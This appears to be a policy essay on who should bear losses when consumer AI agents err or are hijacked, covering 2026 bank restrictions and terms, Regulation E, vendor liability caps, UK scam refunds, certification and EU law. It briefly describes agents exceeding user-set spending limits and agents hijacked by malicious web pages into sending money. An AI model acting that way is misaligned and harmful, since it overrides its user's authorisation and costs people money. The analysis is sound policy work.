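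Three of the largest American banks announced restrictions on AI agents in mid-October, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). JPMorgan Chase said on its quarterly results call that it would block agents from customers' accounts, citing a risk of thousands of "rogue agents". It is building its own tools and won't let outside agents operate in its systems until they are ready. On October 14, Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorize. Citi said it didn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, though customers could still let certain services read their account information.

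JPMorgan's block on agents that use customers' logins took effect in late October, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. Announcing a restriction didn't keep every agent out. On October 23, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed an Axios report that major banks were detecting "unauthorized activity" by agents. An Axios reporter explained that in many cases customers had given their passwords to an agent the bank hadn't vetted, which breaks the bank's terms. The activity was unauthorized in the sense that the bank hadn't allowed it, but it could well count as authorized under Regulation E because the customer had.

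Citi added a section on outside AI agents to its online service agreement, as PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported on November 20. The section warns customers not to use these agents (Citi, 2026). If a customer uses one anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You", including mistakes, unintended actions and actions that go beyond what the customer allowed, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If the login the customer gave the agent leaks, Citi will also treat whatever anyone does with it as authorized by the customer. The customer has to monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no obligation to investigate whether an action was valid. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

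Applied to the traveller, Citi's terms would make her pay in all four cases, including for the thief who broke into the vendor's computer.

Wells Fargo can treat requests sent through an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you" and can block such tools, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). The new terms took effect on November 24. The Korea Daily reports that customers are liable even if the agent misunderstands them or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise. It also reports that PNC restricted AI transfers and payments it hadn't authorized, and that Bank of America warned customers not to give agents their logins.

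Truist's terms take effect on January 14, 2027. Agents may connect only by a method the bank has approved, and so far it has approved none, according to Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, the bank may treat its instructions as authorized, "subject to applicable law", until she changes her login or tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission. This wording is much closer than Citi's to Regulation E's rule for a co-worker with a card.

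Months before Wells Fargo added its clause on AI, it already held customers responsible for people they had allowed to use their accounts. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated all actions by such a person as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. The November terms treat software in much the same way.

### How far the new terms can go

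The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives a customer's rights under it, and under Regulation E no agreement can make her pay more for an unauthorized transfer than the limits in the table above. In 2021 guidance on a very similar case, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a bank can't rely on a contract term that removes a customer's protection because she shared her account information with a third party. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and the bureau acknowledges in it that a customer may have given the third party real authority.

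Citi's clause about leaked logins therefore looks hard to enforce for transfers that Regulation E covers. The traveller didn't give the thief her login, and Citi can't make him an authorized user through its agreement. The clause on investigations has a similar problem, because a bank has to investigate when a customer reports an error in time, regardless of its agreement.

The terms are more likely to hold up where the law already favors the bank, as it does when an agent misreads a date or overspends. They could also help the bank when an agent is hijacked, because a traveller who connected the agent after reading that she would be responsible for its "unintended actions" will find it harder to persuade a judge that she never accepted the risk. The terms may matter more for wire transfers, which mostly fall outside Regulation E. A customer can bear the loss from a fraudulent wire if the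 bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that she had agreed to, and under Citi's agreement she acknowledges that the bank's procedures are commercially reasonable.

A contract term can also save a bank money even if no court rules on it. A customer who reads that she is responsible for her agent may not ask for a refund she is legally owed. If she asks and the bank refuses, she may struggle to find a lawyer for a $2,000 dispute, although a bank that loses has to pay the customer's reasonable legal fees. Wells Fargo's May agreement also requires private arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions, so customers with the same complaint can't easily combine their claims.

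Regulators had privately welcomed the restrictions on access in October, according to Albu, though some officials thought the law needed clarifying. They responded less favorably to the terms on liability. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking at whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. These reactions are compatible because keeping agents out prevents losses, while changing the terms only determines who pays for them.

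### Safety, or cheap deposits?

The banks have a reasonable safety argument. An agent with a password can usually do everything its owner can, and a bank can't inspect the agent's instructions or tell whether a web page has hijacked it. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and says it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. If courts decide banks must refund customers whose agents are hijacked, banks would be paying for weaknesses in software they didn't choose and can't fix. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, complained that technology companies were treating people's money "like children with a new toy" and said AI developers should share responsibility for the losses.

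Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. American checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, and most people don't bother to move their spare cash elsewhere. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, warned in a report that agents could do this automatically, moving the cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking could then earn $330–500 a year on it instead of about $10.

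Albu gives the report's figures for JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, which together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. This is an upper estimate, because customers would leave some of that money where it is to pay bills. But even a tenth of that cost would be $4.7 billion a year, and nobody has shown that agents have caused banks losses on that scale. The economist also warned that losing cheap deposits would affect banks' ability to lend, so the harm might extend beyond their shareholders.

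Both motives would lead a bank to block agents, so the October restrictions don't show which matters more. What banks allow later will be better evidence. A transfer to the customer's own savings account at another bank is less dangerous than a payment to a stranger, because the money stays in the customer's name. If a bank later let agents shop but still blocked those transfers, safety would be a poor explanation for the block.

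### What vendors accept

The companies that make the agents have accepted very little liability in their standard terms. In their general consumer terms from 2025, before dots and Muse existed, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic supplied their services without guarantees. Each limited what it would owe a customer to $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the past 12 months (six months for Anthropic), whichever was more.

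On those terms, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year of ChatGPT Plus could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, or 12% of the $2,000 the attacker took. Someone using Muse for free could recover at most $100 from Meta, or 5%. The agents' own terms may differ, and consumer law in some places, including Britain and the EU, restricts how far a company can limit its liability. Still, neither OpenAI nor Meta seems to have promised to reimburse users for their agents' mistakes.

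A vendor that handles payments could have duties that its terms can't remove. Under Regulation E, a company that gives consumers a means of access to their accounts and agrees to provide electronic transfers can count as a financial institution, even if it isn't a bank. It must then investigate errors and limit customers' losses as a bank would. Whether this applies to a service like ChatGPT Wallet depends on how it works and what the company has agreed to do. A vendor that only types a customer's password into her bank's website probably has no such duties.

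The traveller who loses $2,000 to a hijacking could therefore find that her bank treats the payment as authorized and that the vendor owes her $240. She would bear the remaining $1,760, although she was the least able to stop the attack.

### Paying for protection

American Express has gone further than the law requires. It is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, according to the personal finance magazine Kiplinger. *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, which Kiplinger published in November 2026, mentions the cover in a list of tips but gives no price, limit or exclusions. Customers would want to know whether it applies to any agent or only to ones registered with American Express, whether they have to prove what they told the agent, and whether it covers hijacking as well as mistakes. If the cover requires a registered agent,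 someone who runs OpenClaw at home might get nothing.

A card company can probably afford some cover of this kind. At the error rate assumed earlier, 1 wrong date in 200, covering a $400 ticket would cost it at most $2 on average. If the airline pays a card fee of 2.5%, the company collects $10 on the sale, although rewards and other costs use up much of that. The cover would be much more expensive if customers claimed for tickets they had changed their minds about, and the company would need some record of the original request to tell those claims from agent errors.

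Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity verification company Nametag, who calls the current situation "the new refund trap". He thinks agents should have to prove again who is behind them when they buy something, a check that would suit his company's business. He also suggests low-cost precautions, such as letting the agent read accounts but not move money, or giving it a separate checking account with a small balance.

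The separate account limits the traveller's loss whatever the courts decide. If she keeps $500 in it, a hijacked agent can take $500 instead of $2,000. She has to make sure the account can't go overdrawn or draw on her savings automatically, and that the agent doesn't also have the login to her main account. She also has to top it up before a large purchase, which takes a little time, and a booking will occasionally fail.

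### How much have agents lost?

Reliable totals for consumers' losses through agents are still missing. The banks that announced restrictions in October described only risks and agents they had detected. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses in 2024, but that figure covers every kind of scam and predates the current products.

Under the banks' new terms, fraud figures could understate what customers lose. If a bank treats everything an agent does as authorized, it may never record a hijacking as fraud, and a customer who believes the terms may not report it at all. To get a usable total, banks would have to keep a separate record of every complaint that involves an agent, including the ones they reject.

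## Which party should pay, and by what rule?

Economists usually recommend charging a loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That is the vendor when an agent's isolation fails, the bank and the vendor together when a payment is suspicious, and partly the user when a permission is badly chosen. Past changes in payment rules suggest that companies prevent more fraud once they have to pay for it, though some of the fraud moves to payments the rules don't cover. New EU law makes vendors liable for some harm from defective software, but not for stolen money alone.

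### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent a given harm at the lowest cost, even if another party is more to blame. Moore applies this principle to online fraud in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, arguing that banks should cover more of the losses even when the customer made the mistake, because banks see far more attacks than any customer does.

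In the earlier example, a form of containment avoids $100 of expected losses a year, half of them the user's and half other people's. It costs the user $70 to arrange and the vendor $30 to build in, so the vendor is the cheapest cost avoider. If the vendor has to pay for the losses, it will spend $30 to avoid $100 in losses. The rule would matter less if users and vendors could bargain easily, because a user who was liable could pay the vendor to build the protection. But she can't tell whether the vendor has built it, and the friend whose letters are in her mailbox isn't part of the bargain.

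A party that could easily prevent a harm may not know about the danger. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore suggested asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. Matt Robb could have taken a few seconds to stop Muse from answering Marketplace messages, but Meta was in a better position to know that letting Muse answer them might bring a stranger to his door.

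| Harm | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the isolation | Vendor | One repair protects every user, and users can't inspect the software |
| A poor choice of permissions | Vendor for the defaults and explanations, user for the final choice | The vendor knows what a permission allows, and the user knows what she wants |
| A weak check on payments | Bank and vendor together | The bank can investigate the recipient, and the vendor knows what the user asked for |
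| A malicious add-on | Operator of the add-on catalogue | It can check each add-on once and remove it for everyone |

Payments are the hardest case because no single company has all the information. Moore suggests considering how much a company can know about a fraud and how much the fraud depends on its service. A money-transfer company such as Western Union often can't tell what a payment is for. PayPal had more information when Moore lost $789.99 in April 2024. A scammer had opened a PayPal account and used it to send him a payment request, which he paid after a misunderstanding with his spouse. He reported it the next evening, and PayPal closed the case 18 minutes later because he had made the payment himself. It didn't suggest calling his bank, although the payment didn't clear for more than another day.

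The same answer could apply to a traveller whose hijacked agent sends $2,000 to a stranger. Her bank may be able to see that the recipient's account is new or has received stolen money before. The vendor knows that she asked for one ticket costing at most $400. If the vendor passed that limit on, the bank could decline the transfer. If the rule makes only one of them pay, the other has little reason to help.

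### When both sides have to take care

Calabresi's principle is simplest to apply when one party can take all the necessary precautions, but often the vendor and the user both need to act. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such cases in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). To illustrate his reasoning, suppose the example also includes another $20 a year in losses from purchases that users approve without reading. Containment can't prevent these losses, but the user can, by spending $5 worth of time reading payment prompts.

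| Rule | Does the vendor build containment? | Does the user read payment prompts? | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses stay where they fall | No | Yes | $105 |
| Vendor pays for every loss | Yes | No | $50 |
| Vendor pays only if it left out containment | Yes | Yes | $35 |
| Vendor pays unless the user was careless | Yes | Yes | $35 |

If the vendor pays for every loss, the user has no financial reason to read the prompts. Either of two other rules gets both parties to take care. Under the first, the vendor pays only when it has left out containment, so it builds the containment, and the user reads the prompts because the remaining losses are hers. Under the second, the vendor pays unless the user was careless, so she reads the prompts to avoid losing her refund.

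However, a court then has to decide what counts as careful. Expecting someone to read 50 prompts a day would be unreasonable, and only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If courts treated every approval as informed consent, a vendor could escape liability by adding prompts, even if nobody read them. A fairer test would be whether the prompt clearly showed the recipient, the amount and any unusual consequence, and whether the agent had asked too often for anyone to keep paying attention.

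Shavell also considered how much of a risky activity people choose to do. A vendor that pays only when it is careless has no reason to discourage users from delegating riskier purchases, because it doesn't pay for losses that happen despite its care. A vendor that pays for all losses does have a reason, but its users may delegate too much because they expect refunds. Shavell showed that no liability rule leads both sides to choose the right amount of both care and activity.

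### What happened when payment losses moved

The oldest evidence comes from disputes over cash machine transactions. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, whereas in Britain the burden of proof was on the customer. Anderson (1993) explains in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that the American rule followed a case in which a court believed a customer over her bank's experts. The American rule invited false claims, but they cost the average bank there only about $15,000 a year.

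In one British case, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank didn't believe her when she complained, and the thefts were discovered only because the clerk confessed. Moore says the two countries' banks used similar technology and attributes Britain's higher fraud losses to the liability rule.

This comparison of two countries can't prove that liability caused the difference, because it doesn't follow the same banks before and after a change. Anderson was also advising customers who were suing British banks. His own account shows that technology mattered too. Italy had the worst card forgery, partly because its cash machines usually couldn't check an account with the bank before paying out.

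Moore finds a similar pattern in crimes reported to the FBI. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes where banks or other intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud, and $11.5 billion to crimes where they usually don't, such as investment scams. From 2021 to 2023, losses in the first group fell by 31%, while losses in the second rose by 72%. But the groups contain different crimes, and banks may find investment scams harder to stop whoever pays. Customers whose banks have refunded them also have less reason to contact the FBI.

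In October 2015, card networks changed who pays for counterfeit card fraud in American shops. Before then, the bank that issued the card usually paid. Under the new rules, the shop paid if the original card had a chip and the shop couldn't read chips, which gave shops a reason to buy new terminals. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, such as online purchases with stolen card numbers, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. These totals can't show how much the rule contributed, because the chips arrived at the same time and online shopping was already growing.

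Britain had a similar experience earlier. After it replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in remote purchases rose sharply, according to Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*. The banks had underestimated how easily criminals could copy British cards and use them abroad. The change also hurt some customers, because a forged signature had never made customers liable for a payment, but banks could now treat a correct PIN as evidence that the customer had made the payment or been careless.

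Moore and Anderson describe a model that helps explain such surprises. A company that doesn't know where criminals will attack can sensibly protect only a few points, wait for an attack, then repair whatever failed. Making a vendor liable may therefore lead it to fix flaws quickly without preventing the first attack. That works reasonably well when the loss is a payment that can be refunded, but not when private letters leak, because a refund can't make them private again.

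### Britain's compulsory refunds

The closest precedent for a hijacked agent is Britain's rule on scams in which a criminal persuades someone to send him money. Before October 2024, many large banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, and the bank that received the money generally paid nothing. Now the sending bank has to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 and can recover half from the receiving bank. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who didn't take enough care, but it can't do either if a vulnerability made the customer less able to protect herself. The rule covers people whom criminals deceive, so it isn't clear whether it would cover someone whose agent was deceived.

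Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of the first year commissioned by the regulator, found that the share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%, and the value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level. Banks paid out about the same total as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount. They also spent an estimated £31–42 million more a year on detecting and preventing fraud. Counting only claims within the rule's scope, banks had returned 88% of the money by March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

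| Effect | £ million per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | +73 |
| Banks' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | +17 to +29 |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims haven't yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit after these adjustments | −4 to +8 |

The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the companies that had the most to lose. Incoming fraud rates fell by 52–94% at the five companies where they had been highest, and by at most 23% at the five where they had been lowest. Companies with unusually high fraud in one year often have less in the next anyway, so this pattern overstates the effect of the rule. But managers gave the rule as a reason for spending more, and one called it "the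 main driver behind the investment", so the rule probably caused part of the fall.

Frontier Economics found no evidence to support some people's fear that customers would become careless if they expected refunds. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, though some banks said this exception was hard to use. But only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so the British evidence doesn't yet show what people do when everyone expects a refund.

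About 69% of the scams, accounting for 30% of the money, began on online platforms, which don't share the cost of refunds. Agent vendors would be in a similar position if banks alone had to refund payments by hijacked agents. The banks would probably improve their checks, but the vendors would have little new reason to make their agents harder to hijack.

### Five rules for agents

The table compares five possible rules, using the protection that costs the user $70 and the vendor $30. It assumes users can't tell which agents have the protection.

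| Rule | Who pays first | Effect on prices | Who may stop taking care | Small and open-source suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User liability | User for her own losses; other people for theirs | None | Vendor | No new costs |
| Vendor liability | Vendor | Up to $30, plus the cost of remaining refunds | User | A single attack could bankrupt a small vendor; a volunteer project has no money for refunds |
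| Required minimum protections | Vendor for the protection; victims for remaining losses | Up to $30, plus the cost of proving compliance | Vendor, once it meets the minimum | High compliance costs per user |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | The premium, plus up to $30 for containment | Vendor, if containment doesn't lower its premium; user, if she gets full refunds | May not find an insurer |
| Certification in return for access | Vendor for the protection and the audit; victims for remaining losses | Up to $30, plus the cost of the audit | Vendor, between audits | Banks and shops can still refuse uncertified agents |

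A user who is liable only for her own losses won't buy the protection, because it would cost her $70 and save her $50. If she also had to compensate other people, she would buy it, but society would pay $70 for something the vendor could provide for $30. New Zealand's banks tried a version of user liability in 2007, with a code under which a customer could be liable for online fraud if she didn't have up-to-date protective software, and the bank could examine her computer before refunding her, according to techpartner.news' *Online banking fraud*. An equivalent rule for agents would let a bank inspect her agent's settings after a theft, when she would find it hard to prove what they had been.

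Vendor liability works only if the vendor has to pay enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, someone who had paid for a year of ChatGPT Plus could recover at most 12% of a $2,000 loss. A vendor that paid 12% of users' own losses would expect to pay $6 of the $50 in the example, so it would have no reason to spend $30. It would have to pay at least 60% of those losses, or a smaller share if it had to cover other people's losses as well.

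If several vendors compete closely and all face the same $30 cost, the price will rise by nearly that amount. A vendor with little competition may absorb some of it. The average user still gains, since she pays at most $30 more and avoids $50 of losses. But someone who uses her agent only to check a calendar might pay the same $30 to avoid only $5 of losses. Meta can't simply add $30 to the price of a free product, so it might reduce what free users get.

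Liability is hardest on small vendors, because one attack can affect many customers at once. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 users who each pay $20 a month, bringing in $240,000 a year. If one malicious web page takes $2,000 from each of 100 users, refunds would cost $200,000. A vendor that goes bankrupt can't pay those refunds, and the owner of a company with little to lose may take more risks.

Minimum protections avoid this problem because the vendor has to act before anyone is hurt. In 1984 Shavell argued that safety regulation is more useful when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit, while liability is more useful when companies understand the risks better than the regulator does. Both conditions apply to agents. Minimum standards never reduced safety in Tsoy's model, but in Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak standard that applied to a single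 company reduced it.

Compliance has fixed costs, which are much higher per user for small suppliers. A $100,000 audit adds 1 cent per user for a vendor with ten million users and $100 per user for one with a thousand. Meeting a standard can also create false confidence. Many American states don't require a company to tell people about a data breach if the lost data was encrypted. Moore and Anderson cite a 2010 study in which Miller and Tucker found more data breaches at hospitals that used encryption, apparently because employees became careless.

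Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money for refunds. Suppose the vendor is liable for the full $100 and an insurer adds 25% for its expenses and profit. Insuring an agent without containment would cost $125 per user, which the vendor could avoid by spending $30 on containment. But if the insurer can't tell which agents have containment, every vendor pays the same premium and none saves money by building it. Insurers would have to inspect the agents, as a regulator would.

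Users could also be required to carry the insurance, as drivers are in many countries. This might suit OpenClaw, where the user does much of the work a vendor would usually do. Compulsory cover for harm to others would give those harmed someone to claim from, but it would be hard to enforce against people running free software at home.

### Certification in return for access

Banks and shops can refuse to let agents use customers' accounts. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, compare three ways of deciding who gets in:

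- Under platform control, the bank or shop can refuse any agent.
- Under user control, customers have a right to use an agent for anything they could do in the account themselves.
- Under certified delegation, the bank or shop has to admit agents that meet a safety standard and can refuse all others.

In their model, the user, the agent's vendor and the bank each invest before they know how they will divide the gains. For example, a vendor might pay to make its agent work with a particular bank. They bargain afterwards, and each receives a share based on what it adds to every combination of the three. Under platform control, the user and vendor can do nothing in the account without the bank's consent. They expect the bank to take much of the gain, so they invest less.

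User control strengthens their position because they can still achieve something if the bank doesn't cooperate. The vendor's share rises by one-sixth of the value of this alternative. But the vendor still doesn't bear the full cost of harm to the bank or to strangers, so it invests too little in safety. Certification makes access depend on reaching a certain level of investment:

| | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation | Best possible |
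|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's investment | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 | 1.89 |
| Benefit lost compared with the best possible outcome | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% | 0% |

Certification nearly doubles the vendor's investment, but not necessarily its spending on safety. The model combines safety and usefulness in one number, so a vendor that invests more automatically gets a more capable agent as well as a safer one. In the online shopping scenario, $3.73 billion of the yearly gain comes from more productive investment and only $0.05 billion from lower risk. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate how the rules work, and they stress that the simulations don't estimate effects in any real market.

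Certified delegation gave the best result in 13 of the 14 versions of the model tested. However, it requires the vendor to invest 1.96, which is more than the vendor would invest for access alone, so a regulator might have to add subsidies or other incentives. If the standard is too strict, vendors don't apply and the bank keeps its veto. The published risk figures also need checking, because the paper's formula gives a risk cost of about 0.030 at that investment, but its results table lists 0.020.

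The choice of certifier matters because a bank may want to keep rivals out. JPMorgan is building its own AI tools, so it would have a conflict of interest if it also certified other companies' agents. A government agency wouldn't have that conflict but might update its standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu think independent auditors under public supervision would best keep technical judgments separate from the platform's interests. Anderson's experience with security certification suggests vendors shouldn't be free to choose their auditors, even if they pay for the audit.

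Access and liability are separate questions, and the model doesn't determine who should pay for losses. Zhang and Xu suggest making the vendor responsible when an agent exceeds what the user authorised, as with the $650 ticket bought against a $400 limit. The bank would be responsible for negligent login security, and the user for knowingly overriding required warnings. High-risk vendors might have to carry insurance or set money aside.

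### What the law already requires

Two EU laws contain elements of vendor liability and minimum protections. Britain's rules for connected products are much narrower.

| Law | When it applies | Hosted agents | Free agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 | Covered | Covered if supplied commercially; non-commercial open-source software is exempt |
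| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026; most others from December 11, 2027 | Covered if an app or device on the market needs the hosted part to work | Covered if supplied commercially; lighter duties for foundations that support open-source software |
| UK rules for connected products | Since April 29, 2024 | Not covered | Software alone is not covered |

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. Vendors can't exclude this liability in their terms, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce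 it. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault, which gives users a reason to take care.

The directive lets people claim only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Someone whose defective agent destroyed family photographs could have a claim. Stolen money and a useless ticket are purely financial losses, which the directive doesn't cover. The traveller would have to rely on payment rules, her contract or other national law to recover her $2,000.

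Free Muse probably falls under the directive because Meta supplies it as part of its business. Volunteers who develop open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt. If a company uses their software in a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that product. An owner who installs OpenClaw herself may therefore have nobody to claim from, while a customer who buys a ready-made version could claim from the company that sold it.

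The Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum by requiring manufacturers to supply products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The act clearly covers a desktop program like Cowork. It probably also covers the cloud computer behind a phone app, but it may not cover an agent that people use only through a website.

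Britain's rules ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. The rules apply to physical products such as cameras and smart speakers but exempt most desktop and laptop computers, so they do not limit what dots, Muse or OpenClaw may do.

### Will insurers cover the losses?

Some insurers are covering AI risks and others are excluding them, mostly in policies for businesses. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to add these exclusions, so a vendor has to read its own policy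 to know whether it is covered.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began selling liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Catalini and colleagues expect such guarantees to become an important business, with companies charging to accept responsibility for an agent's results. They also recommend liability rules that make companies bear rare but very large losses, which they might otherwise ignore.

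Households have fewer options. Some home insurers sell extra cover for identity theft and online fraud, but a policy that pays only for fraud wouldn't cover a loss caused by an agent that misread a date. If someone hijacked the agent, the insurer might dispute whether the customer had authorised the payment, as a bank might under Regulation E. American Express's promise to cover incorrect purchases by AI comes closer to what a traveller needs, but it applies only to American Express cards.

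Insurance also protects other people less than containment does. Moore and Anderson describe research that distinguishes preventing an attack from reducing the buyer's own loss afterwards. An insurer can refund a user's stolen $2,000, but her friends still receive the fraudulent messages that her hijacked agent sent.

### Should users pay after all?

One argument for making users pay is that it lets them choose how much protection to buy. People use agents for very different things, and someone who shares only her calendar may reasonably prefer a cheaper agent with fewer protections. If vendors have to refund everyone, cautious users pay for the losses of careless ones. Users can also take precautions that nobody else can, such as choosing which mailbox to connect and how much money the agent can access.

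Liability could also keep some useful new agents from reaching the public. Someone who writes a free agent in their spare time can't promise users refunds, and a small company might never launch if one attack could bankrupt it. Large vendors could survive such a rule and might even welcome it, because it would leave them with fewer competitors.

The argument for making vendors and banks pay is that users often can't make an informed choice. They don't know how well an agent's containment works, and most miss a planted attack. A user who chooses a cheaper agent may also expose friends who never agreed to the risk. Vendors and banks can also spread losses across their customers. A $2,000 theft could leave a family struggling for a month, but split among 2,000 customers it would add $1 each, which they would hardly notice.

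The fear that refunds make people careless is a better argument for leaving users a small share of the loss than for leaving them all of it. In the earlier payment prompt example, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the flight has the wrong date, and an even chance that the user would notice the error if she read the prompt. If she gets a full refund, reading it saves her nothing. If she has to pay the first $50, reading it saves her 12.5 cents on average and costs about 2 cents of her time, so she has a reason to read it.

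If the user pays a small share of a loss, the best rule would make the vendor pay the rest when its isolation fails or its agent ignores a clear limit. When an attacker diverts a payment, the vendor and the bank would share the rest. The user would pay in full for a purchase she had specifically approved after seeing the correct details. Agents that are free to use would need separate treatment, because their developers may have no income. The most practical approach may be to require safe default settings from anyone who distributes the software commercially, and to let banks refuse uncertified agents.
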